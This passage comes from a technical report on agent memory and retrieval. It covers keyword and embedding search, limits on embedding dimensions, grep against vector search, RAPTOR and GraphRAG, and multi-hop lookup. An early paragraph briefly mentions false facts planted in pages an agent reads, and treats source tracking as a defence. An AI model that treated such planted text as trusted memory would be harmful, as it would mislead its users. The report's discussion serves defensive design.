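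*Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists several newer systems that also keep old records, including APEX-MEM, which only adds records and resolves changes when a question comes in, and TOKI, which keeps overridden facts in an audit log. Dates and history do not catch every change. If a user moves to Oslo, their old dentist and commute also become out of date, even if no message mentions them.

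### False records and their sources

Once stored, a false statement can come back in every later session instead of disappearing when the conversation ends. It may be a model's mistake, a user's joke, or something planted in a web page or document that the agent was likely to read. If the agent's own statements are stored too, one wrong answer can become a remembered fact. Provenance tracking means recording where each fact came from. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, make the source one of the four parts of every stored fact, and *Time and Space* (2026) describes recent systems that require a link to the exact passage. A harness can then block web pages from overwriting something the user said, and a builder who discovers a bad document can find and remove every fact that came from it. Provenance does not show that a fact is true, as Zep's *Context Graph overview*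 warns its customers. It also helps the model weigh a fact only if the search returns the source with it, which often did not happen in Ding and Wu's test.

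## Searching the stored text

A stored record helps only if the search returns it. Search software can look for the exact words of a question, for text with a similar meaning, or for both, and this choice largely decides which records it misses.

### One search, step by step

Suppose an agent looks after an online shop, and its external store holds 500 pages of incident notes. Someone asks, "Why did card payments fail with error E4012 on March 3?" A typical search has five steps:

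1. Before any question arrives, the software cuts the notes into chunks. At 200 tokens each, 500 pages make about 1,000 chunks.
2. It builds an index. A keyword index lists the chunks that contain each word, and an embedding index holds each chunk's embedding.
3. When the question arrives, the software scores the chunks against it and keeps the best 50.
4. A slower and more accurate model, called a reranker, reads the question alongside each of those 50 chunks and reorders them.
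5. The harness places the top k chunks in the context window. With k = 10, that adds about 2,000 tokens.

Splitting text in the wrong place can make a fact impossible to find. If one chunk ends with "Error E4012 began at 09:14" and the next begins "The cause was an expired certificate", the chunk that gives the cause doesn't contain the error code. To reduce this risk, many systems let neighbouring chunks overlap or split text at natural boundaries. The search tool colgrep, which Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues gave to small coding agents in *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), splits code files into functions, methods and classes. Larger chunks separate fewer facts, but they bring more unrelated text into the context window, and one embedding then has to represent several topics.

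### Scoring a chunk

The standard keyword formula is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. It adds up a score for each word t in the question:

score = Σ IDF(t) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + bL/L̄))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, L is the chunk's length and L̄ is the average chunk length. The constants k₁ and b are usually about 1.2 and 0.75. The first factor, inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. It equals ln(1 + (N − Nₜ + 0.5)/(Nₜ + 0.5)), where N is the number of chunks and Nₜ is the number containing the word.

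If "payments" occurs in 100 of the 1,000 chunks and "E4012" in two, their weights are 2.3 and 6.0. In a chunk of average length, one mention of a word adds exactly its weight to the chunk's score. Each further mention adds less, so five mentions of "payments" add 4.1, less than one mention of "E4012".

Grep, a command-line tool, returns every line that matches a string or pattern, such as "E40" followed by two digits. It needs no index and always searches the current files, but it doesn't rank lines by relevance or match them by meaning. An agent that searches for "payments" may get hundreds of lines back, and one that searches for "card failure" gets nothing if the notes say "declined transactions".

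Embedding search can match those two phrases. Each embedding is a vector of several hundred to about 4,000 numbers, and most systems scale every vector to length one. To score a chunk, the software takes the dot product of its vector and the question's vector, multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score should indicate a closer match in meaning. Because the chunk vectors are computed in advance, each question needs only one new embedding. The drawback is that the model has to summarise each chunk in one vector before anyone asks a question. It may also give E4012 and E4021 almost the same vector.

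Multi-vector models, such as the ColBERT family, keep a vector for every token. For each token in the question, the software finds the most similar token in the chunk, then adds up the similarity scores. This preserves exact names much better but takes more storage, since a 200-token chunk has up to 200 vectors.

A reranker processes the question and a chunk together, so it can detect that a note about E4012 describes an incident in February. Running it on all 1,000 chunks for every question would be slow, so it runs only on the results of a faster search. Builders can also merge the ranked lists from keyword search and embedding search before reranking. The usual method, reciprocal rank fusion, scores each chunk by adding 1/(60 + rank) from each list. It uses only ranks because the two searches' scores are on different scales.

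### Recall and precision at k

Suppose the question about E4012 needs four chunks, which record the alert, the first diagnosis, the fix and a later correction to the diagnosis. The search ranks them 1st, 4th, 9th and 30th. Recall at k is the share of the needed chunks that appear in the top k results, and precision at k is the share of the top k results that are needed.

| k | Needed chunks returned | Recall | Precision |
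|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 3 | 75% | 30% |
| 30 | 4 | 100% | 13% |

With k = 10, the model receives the first diagnosis without the correction and will probably give the wrong cause. With k = 30, it receives the correction along with 26 unneeded chunks. A perfect reranker given the top 50 would put the four needed chunks first, so k = 4 would be enough. But no reranker can recover a chunk that the first search ranked 51st, so a builder should tune the first search for recall and use the reranker to improve precision.

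### A limit on single-vector search

Each question vector puts the chunks in one order, so it picks out one set of k chunks. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions, or numbers per vector, a system needs if some question must be able to retrieve every possible set. They proved that

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

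Here d is the number of dimensions, n is the number of documents, and k is the number of documents that each question should return. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. All vectors have length one. For every set of k documents, there must be a question vector that scores each document in the set at least 2γ above every document outside it, where γ is the margin.

The proof packs balls into a larger ball. For any two different sets, some document is only in the first and another is only in the second. The first document must score at least 2γ higher than the second against the first set's question vector, and at least 2γ lower against the second set's. The two question vectors must then be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around all the question vectors don't overlap. These balls all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, volume grows as the radius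 to the power d, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ balls fit. There is one ball for each set, so C(n, k) can't exceed (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

Weller and colleagues use γ = 0.1, which they describe as roughly standard for current models. There are about 10²⁴² ways to choose k = 100 documents from 10,000. The natural logarithm of that number is 556.8, and dividing it by ln 11 (2.398) shows that the system needs at least 233 dimensions. For k = 1,000 it needs at least 1,354, which is more than most web-scale search systems use.

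These figures can mislead because the bound assumes that somebody might ask for any set, including 100 incident notes with nothing in common. Real questions ask for a tiny fraction of the possible sets. The bound also doesn't cover systems that are allowed a few mistakes.

A margin of γ = 0.1 is also impossible for sets this large. Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *R²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, calculated the largest gap in scores that vectors can guarantee for every set, however many dimensions they have, as n/√(k(n − 1)(n − k)). For 10,000 documents, the gap is 0.10 at k = 100 and 0.03 at k = 1,000, but γ = 0.1 requires 0.2. Vectors with 233 dimensions therefore can't achieve this margin, and adding dimensions wouldn't help. At γ = 0.05, which is just about achievable for k = 100, Weller and colleagues' formula gives 183 dimensions. Bangachev, Bresler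 and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, proved that the number of dimensions needed for the best possible margin grows in proportion to k log(n/k), so it rises only slowly as the store gets bigger.

If any positive gap is acceptable, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents. However, the known construction guarantees a gap of only about 10⁻⁸⁶⁰ for 10,000 documents and k = 100, which is far too small for the usual computer number formats.

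The largest guaranteed gap between the scores of right and wrong records shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the number of records a question must retrieve. The gap is therefore small when a single question needs many scattered records, and adding dimensions can't remove this limit.

### A simple task that embeddings fail

Weller and colleagues also built a data set, LIMIT, to test the problem in ordinary language. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things one person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?" Exactly two documents answer each question. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair of them. A smaller version contains only those 46 documents.

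| Recall (%) | Top 2 of 50,000 | Top 100 of 50,000 | Top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (multi-vector) | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| Promptriever (single vector) | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| Gemini Embedding (single vector) | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 Embedding (single vector) | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a reranker, read the 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in one call and got every answer right. So the task is easy for a model that can read the question and the documents together.

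BM25 does well because the questions and documents use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89 per cent and Qwen3's by 39 per cent. BM25 ended up below most of the single-vector models.

The number of dimensions is probably not the main reason for the failures. Scores did rise with longer vectors, but *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough in theory, which is only five when k = 2. Weller and colleagues fitted the 46-document version into 12 dimensions by adjusting the vectors directly, without a language model. The number of dimensions this method needed rose steadily with the number of documents. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the exercise with a different training objective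 and needed close to five dimensions almost regardless of how many documents there were, so much of that rise came from the training method.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, found that good query vectors nearly always existed but embedding models failed to produce them. They kept the document vectors fixed and, for each question, calculated a query vector that would retrieve the right documents as well as possible. On 20 data sets, including LIMIT, these vectors usually reached at least 95 per cent recall, while the query vectors from the embedding models rarely passed 50 per cent and were often below 25.

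Training on similar questions did not fix this. After fine-tuning on 70 per cent of LIMIT's questions, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model answered all of those correctly but had a recall of 6.8 per cent on the rest. The multi-vector model reached 99.8 per cent on the same unseen questions. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose relevant documents often share few words with the question, Qwen3's recall was 98 per cent in training and 25 per cent on unseen questions. Wikum and colleagues caution that a better training method might close some of the gap.

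Multi-vector models also have theoretical support. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs ranking tasks that need exponentially long single vectors but only moderately sized multi-vector representations. On ANDOR, the paper's own benchmark, multi-vector models beat single-vector ones and improved much more with fine-tuning. If single-vector search misses records, adding keyword search or a multi-vector model is therefore a better first step than using longer embeddings.

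### Grep against vector search in an agent

An agent can search several times and change its terms after seeing the results, which makes up for some of grep's weaknesses. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could search only with grep to agents that could search only by embedding, with a reranker, on 116 questions from LongMemEval, the benchmark of long conversations. Both groups searched the conversation and a list of dated events that software had extracted from it.

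The study tested ten pairings of five models with four harnesses: the team's own, Chronos, and the command-line agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The harness either put the search results directly into the model's input or saved them in a file that the model had to open.

| Accuracy (%) | Grep, direct | Vector, direct | Grep, file | Vector, file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Chronos | 93.1 | 83.6 | 80.2 | 81.9 |
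| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 76.7 | 75.0 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4 in Chronos | 89.7 | 81.9 | 87.1 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 93.1 | 75.9 | 55.2 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Chronos | 86.2 | 62.9 | 85.3 | 72.4 |
| Average of all ten pairings | 83.8 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 72.4 |

Grep won all ten pairings with direct results, by 2 to 23 points. Sen and colleagues suggest this is because most LongMemEval questions are about exact details, such as dates and counts, which a well-chosen search string can find. Chronos also starts each run with 15 vector results, so embeddings may have contributed to its grep scores.

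The harness affected scores about as much as the search method did. The same Opus model with the same grep tool scored 16 points higher in Chronos than in Claude Code. Saving the results to a file removed grep's average advantage and lowered GPT-5.4's score in Codex by 38 points. The agent had found the same text but needed an extra step to read it.

In a second experiment, Sen and colleagues varied the amount of unrelated history. They kept the sessions that contained the answer and added others from the same conversation record, for totals of 5, 10, 20 and 30 sessions, and then the full history of 39 to 66. The results don't show vector search overtaking grep as the store grows. In Chronos, vector search led on four of the five models with five sessions and tied with grep on the fifth. With the full history, it led on three. In Claude Code, grep led at every size, and Opus scored 91.4 per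 cent with five sessions and 94.0 with the full history.

This experiment deserves less weight than the first. Its full-history condition should match the first experiment, yet Opus with grep in Claude Code scored 94.0 per cent here and 76.7 there. In the same harness, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 81.9 here and 55.2 there. With 116 questions, chance can move a score by about seven points, but not by 17 or 27. Five of the nine rows of grep scores also rise and fall in almost exactly the same proportions, which is very unlikely for separate runs with different models. The experiment is good evidence that which method scores higher depends on the harness, but poor evidence about how either method performs as the store grows.

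### Searching code

*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, August 2026) seems to point the other way. It compared two designs on 720 questions about 15 Python projects, for example where a program uses a certain setting. In one design, an agent searched an embedding index and could open files. In the other, a planning agent sent a second agent to explore the files with grep and similar commands and report back. With four models, the index design answered 65.2 per cent of questions correctly and the exploring design 46.2 per cent. Each correct answer cost $0.32 with the index and $0.74 without it.

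The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grep, because the exploring design also had to pass information between two agents. That hand-off caused 41.8 per cent of its failures, and in nine out of ten of those cases the agent still gave a fluent, confident answer. Without these failures, the exploring design had 576 failures and the index design 631. Some of the omitted questions would have gone wrong anyway, so this doesn't show that grep is better, but the study gives little reason to think it worse. The gap between the designs also varied by model, from 6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 50 with Gemini 3 Flash.

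In 53.6 per cent of the index design's failures, the agent searched at length and never found the right file. The study used fixed copies of the projects, which suits an index. Embedding all 15 cost less than a dollar, but if a project changes many times a day, somebody has to build software to keep its index up to date, whereas grep always reads the latest files.

Lasbordes and colleagues made a closer comparison by training the same small models, with either grep or colgrep, to find the files that need changing to fix a reported bug. Colgrep ranks code with a multi-vector model and can first filter it by an exact pattern. Before training, a model with 1.7 billion parameters found 56.5 per cent of the right files with colgrep and 26.1 per cent with grep. After training, the gap was small, with colgrep scoring 67.3 and grep 63.8 on F1, which combines precision and recall. The grep version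 was better at naming the exact function to change, scoring 25.1 against 9.5. One of the paper's authors developed colgrep, but the results fit a plausible explanation, which is that a weak model struggles to guess the names a programmer used and semantic search lets it describe the behaviour instead.

A stronger model can guess more names, but may use many more tokens. In *LMEB* (2026), a benchmark for searching long-term memories, an agent running grep with DeepSeek-V4-Flash found relevant records in LoCoMo conversations better than embedding search did. It used an average of 80,300 tokens for each question that needed one record, several times the length of a whole LoCoMo dialogue, and 208,600 for each question that needed several. At DeepSeek's prices, that was less than one US cent per question, but on a more expensive model it could cost more than sending the full conversation.

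### Choosing a search method

Exact search works better when the question contains a distinctive string that the answer is also likely to contain, such as an error code, a person's name or a function name. It also suits files that change constantly, and strong models that can try several search terms. Similarity search works better when a small model does the searching, or when the person asking doesn't know the words in the record, for example when they ask about "card failure" and the record contains "declined transactions".

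Most agents get both kinds of question, so the safest design offers both keyword and embedding search. Keyword search is easy to add because it needs no embedding model, and a reranker can sort the merged results. This is not enough for some questions, where the agent must read one record to learn what to search for next, or where the needed record doesn't resemble the question.

A builder should compare search methods inside the harness that will run the finished agent, with the same models and the same way of delivering results. With GPT-5.4 in Codex, for example, grep beat vector search by 17 points when results arrived directly, but vector search beat grep by 12 points when they arrived in a file.

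## Summarising a large collection in layers

Suppose the online shop has 5,000 incident reports of two pages each, about four million tokens, and a new manager asks the agent, "What are the main themes of these reports?" A search that returns the closest 20 chunks of 500 tokens gives the model only 0.25 per cent of the text, and that text is poorly chosen because no single chunk resembles the question. A random sample of 300 reports would do better because it would show the most common themes, but it would have about a 50 per cent chance of missing a fault that appears in only ten reports.

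Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) warn in *From Local to Global* that a system may present a few retrieved facts as if they summed up the whole collection. The usual remedy is to have a model summarise groups of passages before anyone asks a question, then summarise the summaries, and to store every layer. The two best-known designs differ mainly in how they form the groups.

### RAPTOR

The method of Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *RAPTOR*, builds a tree from the bottom up:

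1. The software cuts the text into chunks of about 100 tokens, without splitting sentences, and embeds each one.
2. It shortens the embeddings and groups similar ones with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats them as points drawn from several overlapping clouds. A chunk can belong to more than one cloud, so a report about an expired certificate and lost sales can go into two clusters.
3. A model summarises each cluster. In Sarthi and colleagues' trees, the average cluster had 6.7 members and the average summary was 131 tokens long.
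4. The software embeds the summaries and repeats steps 2 and 3 until there are too few left to group.

The software chooses the number of clusters that minimises the Bayesian information criterion, p ln N − 2 ln L, where N is the number of chunks, p is the number of parameters in the mixture model, and L is the likelihood of the embeddings under that model. Adding clusters improves the fit, which raises L, but also raises p.

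There are two ways to search the tree. In a descent, the software picks the k top-level summaries closest to the question, then the k closest among their children, and so on down to the original chunks. In a collapsed search, it ranks the summaries and chunks from all levels together and takes the closest until it has 2,000 tokens, or about 20 passages. The collapsed search did better in a test on 20 documents. Sarthi and colleagues attribute this to the descent always returning the same mix of summaries and details, whatever the question. A descent can also miss the right chunk if the top-level summary above it never mentions its subject.

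Both searches rank by similarity and stop early, so either may miss part of the collection. This mattered little in the original tests, where each question was about one document. For the manager's question, a builder should give the model every summary at one level of the tree.

### Microsoft GraphRAG

Edge and colleagues' GraphRAG does read a whole level for each question. It groups the people and things mentioned in the text, where RAPTOR groups passages:

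1. The software cuts the text into 600-token chunks that overlap by 100 tokens.
2. A model lists the entities in each chunk, such as "payment gateway" and "expired certificate", and the relationships between them, with a short description of each. The software can then ask the model whether it missed any.
3. The software merges entities that have exactly the same name into one node of a graph. Each relationship becomes a link, which gets more weight the more often it appears.
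4. An algorithm called Leiden divides the graph into communities, which are groups of closely linked entities, and divides those into smaller communities.
5. A model writes a report on each community. Reports on small communities draw on the descriptions of their entities and links. For a large community, the software replaces some descriptions with the reports already written on its parts if the full set is too long.
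6. When a question arrives, the software shuffles all the reports from one level and splits them into batches. A model writes a partial answer from each batch and scores its usefulness from 0 to 100. The software discards the zeros, and the model writes the final answer from the best of the rest.

GraphRAG also has a local search for narrower questions. It starts from the entities closest to the question and collects their descriptions, links and low-level reports. A separate use of the same kind of graph is to follow a chain of facts from one document to another.

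### The cost of building and updating

Take a tree over one million tokens in 500-token chunks, with clusters of ten and a 200-token summary for each cluster:

| Level | Passages | Tokens read to write them | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chunks | 2,000 | – | – |
| 1 | 200 | 1,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 20 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 4,000 | 400 |
| 4 | 1 | 400 | 200 |
| All summaries | 223 | 1,044,400 | 44,600 |

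Nearly all the cost is in the first level. Reading the input costs $8.36 at Fable 5.2's price, and a cheaper model could do the work. The cost grows in proportion to the text, so the 5,000 reports would cost four times as much. Real trees cost somewhat more. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) measured 50.2 million tokens of model use to build RAPTOR trees over about 32.3 million tokens of text on one benchmark. That is 1.55 tokens per token of text, compared with 1.09 in the example. The difference is probably due in part to RAPTOR putting some chunks in several clusters.

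When one chunk changes, the model has to rewrite the summary above it at each level. It rewrites four summaries and reads 9,400 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the tokens it read to build the tree. If a document has ten chunks in ten different clusters, changing all of them means rewriting up to 23 summaries and reading 74,400 tokens. That is 7 per cent of the original reading for a change to 0.5 per cent of the text. These figures assume that the clusters stay the same. If the software groups the chunks again, many may move, and most of the tree may need rewriting. A builder can avoid this by adding new chunks to the nearest existing cluster and rebuilding the tree occasionally.

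GraphRAG costs more to build because a model has to extract the entities and links first. Han and colleagues needed 5,560 seconds to index a set of news articles for GraphRAG and 135 seconds for plain retrieval. Questions can also be expensive, depending on the level. Edge and colleagues indexed about a million tokens of podcast transcripts, and the last row below applies Fable 5.2's input price to their token counts:

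| | Top level | Second level | Third level | Lowest level | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports or chunks | 34 | 367 | 969 | 1,310 | 1,669 |
| Tokens read per question | 26,657 | 225,756 | 565,720 | 746,100 | 1,014,611 |
| Input cost per question | $0.21 | $1.81 | $4.53 | $5.97 | $8.12 |

The last column is for a system with no summaries that sends the original text through step 6 in batches. Each question takes about as much processing as building the whole tree in the earlier example, so building a tree reduces the total only from about the second question about the collection.

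### The original results

RAPTOR with GPT-4 scored 82.6 per cent on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on passages of about 5,000 tokens, against a previous best of 62.3. Most of that gain came from GPT-4, as the earlier system used a much weaker model. With GPT-3 answering in both cases, RAPTOR scored 62.4 per cent and plain embedding search scored 60.4. Grouping chunks by meaning also added little. RAPTOR's clusters scored 56.6 per cent, against 55.8 for a tree that summarised every seven consecutive chunks.

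Edge and colleagues tested GraphRAG on the podcasts and on a set of news articles. A model wrote 125 broad questions for each, such as which public figures come up repeatedly in entertainment articles. Another model compared pairs of answers and judged GraphRAG's more comprehensive than those of plain retrieval in 72 to 83 per cent of comparisons, and more diverse in 62 to 82 per cent. Plain retrieval gave more direct answers. GraphRAG's answers contained more separate factual claims, about 32 to 34 compared with 25 to 27, but Edge and colleagues did not check how many were true.

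The system that read the original text in batches did almost as well as GraphRAG. The judge slightly preferred the answers from GraphRAG's lower levels, but the numbers of claims did not differ significantly. Most of the advantage over plain retrieval therefore seems to come from reading the whole collection. Using the summaries instead of the original text reduces the number of tokens needed, by over 97 per cent at the top level.

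### Questions about one detail

Han and colleagues compared the designs using the same chunk size, embedding model and answering model (the small Llama 3.1 8B). The first column below shows F1 scores and the rest show accuracy. The last three columns come from one set of questions about news articles.

| Score (%) | Single facts | Details in novels | Comparing articles | Order of events | No answer in the text |
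|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 64.8 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 30.7 | 96.0 |
| RAPTOR | 60.0 | 57.7 | 55.3 | 45.3 | 90.0 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 46.9 | 60.6 | 50.6 | 80.1 |
| GraphRAG, whole-level search | 54.5 | 30.9 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 19.3 |

Whole-level search was the best method for comparing articles and ordering events, but the worst for details. Its most serious weakness was on questions that the articles could not answer. It correctly identified only 19 per cent of these as unanswerable, compared with 96 per cent for plain retrieval. Broad summaries seem to give a model enough related material to produce an answer even when the fact is missing.

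Some of GraphRAG's advantage came from giving the model more text. Its local search supplied 9,770 tokens per question about the news articles, against 3,631 for plain retrieval. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B answering, plain retrieval scored 65.8 per cent overall and GraphRAG 71.2. When Han and colleagues let plain retrieval return as much text as GraphRAG, its score rose to 71.0. GraphRAG still led by about five points on questions about the order of events.

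Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, found that GraphRAG was similarly weak on single facts. It scored 49.3 per cent on novels and 38.6 on medical guidelines, while plain retrieval with a reranker scored 60.9 and 64.7. On questions that required combining several passages, GraphRAG scored higher than plain retrieval on the novels (64.4 against 51.3) but much lower on the guidelines (41.9 against 65.8). GraphRAG's whole-level search used about 331,000 tokens per question on the novels, compared with 3,441 for RAPTOR and 879 for plain retrieval.

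### Questions about the whole collection

None of these comparisons establishes how well layered summaries answer the manager's question. The standard benchmarks use questions about particular people or events. Broad questions rarely have an agreed correct answer, so researchers often use a model to judge the responses. *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG* still used this method in 2026, with 125 generated questions and a majority vote among several judge models.

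Han and colleagues showed how unreliable a single judge can be. When GPT-4o compared answers from GraphRAG's local search and plain retrieval on questions about meetings, it rated GraphRAG's answer more comprehensive 97 per cent of the time when that answer came first and 12 per cent of the time when it came second. The order also affected the newer GPT-5.4, but less. Averaged over both orders, both judges rated whole-level search more diverse but less comprehensive than plain retrieval, whereas Edge and colleagues had found it more comprehensive. The questions probably explain much of the difference, since Han and colleagues mostly asked about specific roles or events.

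A study from November 2026 used questions with reference answers. Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue (2026), in *Conversation-as-Data RAG*, asked 32 questions about four meetings of one design team. They compared GraphRAG with HippoRAG and their own CAD-RAG, which both follow links through a graph and return passages without writing summaries first. A person scored each answer from 0 to 2:

| Average score out of 2 | GraphRAG | CAD-RAG | HippoRAG |
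|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting items from several meetings (5 questions) | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Looking up one fact (7 questions) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| All 32 questions | 1.03 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Perez Tapia and colleagues attribute GraphRAG's lead to the summaries it writes in advance. The result on collecting items fits that explanation, but GraphRAG's answers also averaged 265 words, compared with 84 for CAD-RAG and 9 for HippoRAG, so they had more chances to include the right item. The study used GraphRAG's local search and is weak evidence that summaries help with questions spread over several documents. It had no plain-retrieval baseline, so it doesn't show whether summaries beat ordinary search.

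A system can also keep both kinds of index. Han and colleagues had a model send each question to either plain retrieval or GraphRAG, and separately gave the answering model the results of both. On the news articles, with the 70B model, choosing a method for each question improved on the best single method by 1.1 per cent, and combining the results improved on it by 6.4 per cent.

### How errors spread, and pointers to the source

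Each layer of summaries leaves out more detail. In the worked example, a first-level summary replaces 5,000 tokens with 200. If each summary kept one fact in ten, only one in a thousand would reach the third level. Unusual facts are the most likely to disappear, such as one report of a gas leak in a cluster about late deliveries. A search for gas leaks in the top layer would then find nothing. Summaries also tend to drop numbers. A manager who reads "several reports mention late delivery" doesn't learn what share of them do, and finding out still requires labelling and counting the reports.

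Some facts never reach the first summary. Han and colleagues found that the graphs GPT-4o-mini extracted contained only about 66 per cent of the entities that answered their test questions. Lagnese and Gaur (2026) point out in *SelfGraphRAG* that an entity with two names becomes two separate nodes, so the graph loses any link between its appearances. Edge and colleagues think this does little harm, because duplicates usually end up in the same community.

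Models also add false information. In *LinearRAG*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity", which an extraction step may record as a link meaning that he did. That error can then carry into the report on the link's community and the reports on every larger community above it. Zhuang and colleagues argue that such errors grow at higher levels, but they do not measure how often the problem occurs.

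Sarthi and colleagues read 150 of RAPTOR's summaries by hand and found invented details in six, or 4 per cent. None of these details had spread to the summary above. At that rate, about nine of the 223 summaries in the worked example would contain an invention. Six cases are too few to show that inventions rarely spread, since even if four in ten did, the chance of seeing none in six would be about 5 per cent. RAPTOR also has less opportunity for this error than GraphRAG because its first summaries come straight from the text.

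Each summary should keep pointers to its sources. GraphRAG's prompt instructs the model to cite the numbers of the records behind each finding and to leave out anything without support. Each citation lists at most five records, followed by "+more" if there are others, so a theme found in 300 reports comes with only a few examples. The record numbers refer to extracted entities and links, which may be wrong, so each record also needs a pointer to its original chunk. The software can store the complete list of chunks in each cluster without relying on the model to cite them. An agent that finds "certificate failures" in a top-level summary can then open the reports underneath and check the claim before repeating it.

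Pointers from summaries to chunks can't help the agent find a detail that no summary mentions. The original chunks therefore have to stay searchable, as they do in RAPTOR's collapsed search. The agent can use the summaries for questions about the whole collection and search the chunks directly for details such as the gas leak.

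## Following a chain of facts across documents

Multi-hop questions need facts from several records, where one record names the thing to look up in the next. Each lookup is a hop. A search compares every passage with the user's original question, so it tends to find the passage that shares the question's wording and miss the one that is relevant only because of what the first passage names.

### One search, half an answer

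*IndexRAG* (Bao and Shi, 2026) describes a failure on the question "Where was the director of the film Aylwin born?" One document names Henry Edwards as the director, and another gives his birthplace, Weston-super-Mare. An embedding search ranked the film's passage first, but the next two results were about other people in the film business, Jim Wynorski and Frank Launder. The passage on Edwards's birth was in the store but was not retrieved, and the model answered "Henry Edwards".

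The question never names Edwards, so nothing in it points to his biography. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call such a hidden link a bridge entity in *Read the Route*. The online shop's incident notes could cause the same trouble. Suppose someone asks who should have prevented error E4012. One note lists an expired certificate as the cause, and another lists Maria as the person who renews the certificates. The second note mentions neither the error nor the payments.

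### How misses add up along a chain

Suppose an answer depends on a chain of four facts and the agent makes one search for each. The recall figures in the first row are assumptions, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one search finds its fact | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Chance that all four do | 0.80⁴ = 41% | 0.92⁴ = 72% |
| Passages read | 20 | 80 |
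| Precision when all four facts are found | 20% | 5% |

The wider search completes many more chains, but the model reads four times as many passages, and 76 of the 80 are useless. Even then, more than a quarter of the chains are incomplete. Completing 90 per cent of the chains would require a recall of about 0.974 in each search.

Multiplying the recalls assumes that errors are independent, meaning that missing one fact makes missing another neither more nor less likely. Results from Liu and colleagues allow a rough check. They tested several systems on 800 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark of two- to four-hop questions over 11,656 passages, and reported the share of needed passages in each system's top five and the share of questions with every needed passage there. For plain embedding search, multiplying the recalls at each number of hops predicts complete evidence for 43 per cent of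 questions, while the measured figure was 39 per cent. For the five systems with results by number of hops, the predictions were one to seven percentage points too high.

Multiplying recall across hops therefore gives a fair but slightly optimistic estimate of how often a search finds the complete chain. The estimate may be too high partly because a search often finds the obvious passage and misses the hidden one. If this happened on every two-hop question, recall would be 50 per cent and multiplying would predict complete chains for 25 per cent of questions, but the search would find none.

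### Searching again after each fact

The most direct remedy is to search, read, and search again with what the model has learned. IRCoT, which Trivedi and colleagues published in 2023, alternates retrieval with written reasoning:

1. The software searches with the original question and gives the results to the model.
2. The model writes one sentence of reasoning, such as "Henry Edwards directed Aylwin."
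3. The software searches with that sentence, which now contains the missing name, and adds the new results.
4. The loop repeats until the model reaches an answer or a limit on steps.

Later agents give the model more freedom. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) prints the instructions for one of them, Search-R1. Under these instructions, the model must reason each time it gets new information, may search any number of times, and answers when it needs no more outside knowledge. Most agents with a search tool now work in roughly this way.

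Stepwise search finds more evidence but is slow. In Liu and colleagues' test, IRCoT with a 27-billion-parameter model found all the needed passages for 49.6 per cent of MuSiQue questions, about eleven points more than a single embedding search. It took 11.8 seconds per question, compared with 0.07 for the single search. Stepwise search also did not always improve the answers. Bao and Shi ran IRCoT with the small GPT-4o-mini on three benchmarks, and it averaged an F1 of 41.6, compared with 47.1 for a single search. They did not isolate the cause, but the loop returned 20 passages at each of three steps, so the model's input may have contained many distractors.

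An early mistake can also misdirect every later search. *Question-Adaptive Graph Learning for Multi-hop Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) found that all the methods it tested got worse as the number of hops rose. It attributed the weak results of stepwise methods on long chains partly to accumulated errors.

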